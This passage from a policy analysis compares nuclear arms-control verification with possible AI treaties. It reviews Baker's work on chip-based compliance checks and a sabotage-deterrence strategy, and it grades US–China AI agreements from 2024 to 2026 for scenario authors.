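Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, partly because the paper covers only rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips. One such rule would stop training if a model scored too high on an agreed test of cyberattack ability. Baker also assumes that mechanisms built into the chips would help check compliance.

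Baker compares the likely obstacles with those that nuclear inspectors overcame. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If engineers can design chips that prove compliance without revealing data or software, inspectors would learn few other secrets. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk solved a similar problem by showing only enough of each missile to identify it. Baker also estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear plant inspections that states already accept.

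The lack of precedent is a further obstacle. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. For example, international inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting a limited system for AI early, so that governments can strengthen it quickly if they ever want to.

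The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. But they faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody would know about a violation they missed. An earlier system failed badly in Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections of its declared sites.

Another weakness of the method is that Baker calls an obstacle manageable if some nuclear agreement overcame one at least as bad, but AI negotiators would have to overcome every obstacle in the same agreement. If the problems of secrecy, cost and precedent each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all three would be 51 per cent.

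The most serious objection is that governments may not care enough about AI security to accept burdensome inspections. Baker concedes that they are probably less willing to accept them for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority in 2023, but replies that this could change as the risks become more pressing. It has changed at least enough that American and Chinese leaders now discuss AI at summits, though neither government has offered to admit inspectors.

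Baker disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe less than it seems. Vaynman and Volpe mainly discuss limits on military uses of AI, where an inspector would have to examine the model. Baker's rules apply to large training runs for any purpose and depend on chips that can keep information secret, which were still a research project in 2023. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four co-authors described six ways to check compliance, including devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers, but warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested.

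In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on nuclear deterrence rather than nuclear treaties. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give that rival lasting dominance, and that fear of sabotage could restrain everyone. This might work without inspectors, but a state would still have to know what its rival is training. The threat of sabotage also worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because a government that expects sabotage will be reluctant to reveal where its chips are.

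### Would tension matter more or less?

If Vaynman and Volpe are right about AI, tension matters less than it did for nuclear weapons, because friendly rivals would fail to agree on limits just as hostile ones would. They suggest that domestic politics and the balance of power may have little influence where the technology is the main obstacle. Coordination on limits would then be independent of tension, but only because it would always fail, so a separate axis for it would be no use to a scenario author.

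If Baker is right, partial progress on monitoring could strengthen the link between tension and coordination. In the earlier example of a closed deal, greater hostility changed the outcome only when the chance of detecting a cheater was between 61 and 74 per cent. Suppose better chips raised that chance from 30 to 70 per cent. An AI agreement would go from impossible to dependent on relations between the two powers. A further rise to 90 per cent would make agreement possible for both the friendlier and the more hostile pair. The numbers are invented to illustrate the point.

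This applies only to limits. Talks and declarations need no monitoring, so rivals could agree to them in either case. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talks and declarations on AI.

### US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

The table grades the main steps on the same four-grade scale as the nuclear agreements.

| Date | What the two governments agreed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
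| May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI, according to China | Declaration |
| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Communication channel, on paper |
| November 2026 | Guardrails in principle, and human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Declaration |

Joe Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement in the last months of Biden's presidency. It set no rules for checking compliance, and neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide on nuclear war. AFP reported that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

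After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). The White House's summary of the results, its *Fact Sheet* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. The American government was not denying that the two countries would talk, since Bessent had told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol" on AI.

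Competition was fierce at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Washington had recently sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces. The White House had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI business with Chinese founders.

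The most substantial agreement so far came in September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, when both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Officials from both countries had discussed AI alongside trade shortly before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

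This time the two official texts nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides would use Trump's term. The Chinese text, however, does not use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so readers of the American text could think the governments had agreed to discuss something much more specific than AI in general.

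Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. That makes the channel weaker than the 1988 agreement on missile launches, which specifies what each government has to report. The 1963 hotline is a closer comparison, since leaders could decide when to use it. China and the United States also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

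In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in their public remarks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

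The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The military understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that one officer switched the system on last week. The understanding restricts behaviour rather than the technology, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, but their recommendation assumes that a rival can observe the effects of a violation. A missile does the same damage whether or not a person approved the launch, so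 even a confirmed attack might not show that anyone had broken the rule.

Friendliness between Trump and Xi did not end their countries' competition over AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Those controls limit China's access to chips, but they aren't arms control, because China has not agreed to them.

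The talks show that two governments can discuss AI risks while sanctioning each other's companies and competing for the same technology. This fits the US–Soviet event data, in which the two rivals kept talking through their worst years. The governments in the AI talks have not agreed to any limits, so the talks are not evidence that rivals can do so under high tension. The talks are also not a clear case of failure in calm years, because the dialogue is only months old and, although the leaders were friendly in 2026, relations were tense over technology, Taiwan and Iran.

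A scenario author should therefore count the agreements reached up to December 2026 as communication that sets no limits on AI. The September channel could still matter later, if Baker is right that strong systems develop from weak ones. A modest next step would be a written list of incidents that each side must report, which would not require either government to admit inspectors or give up chips.
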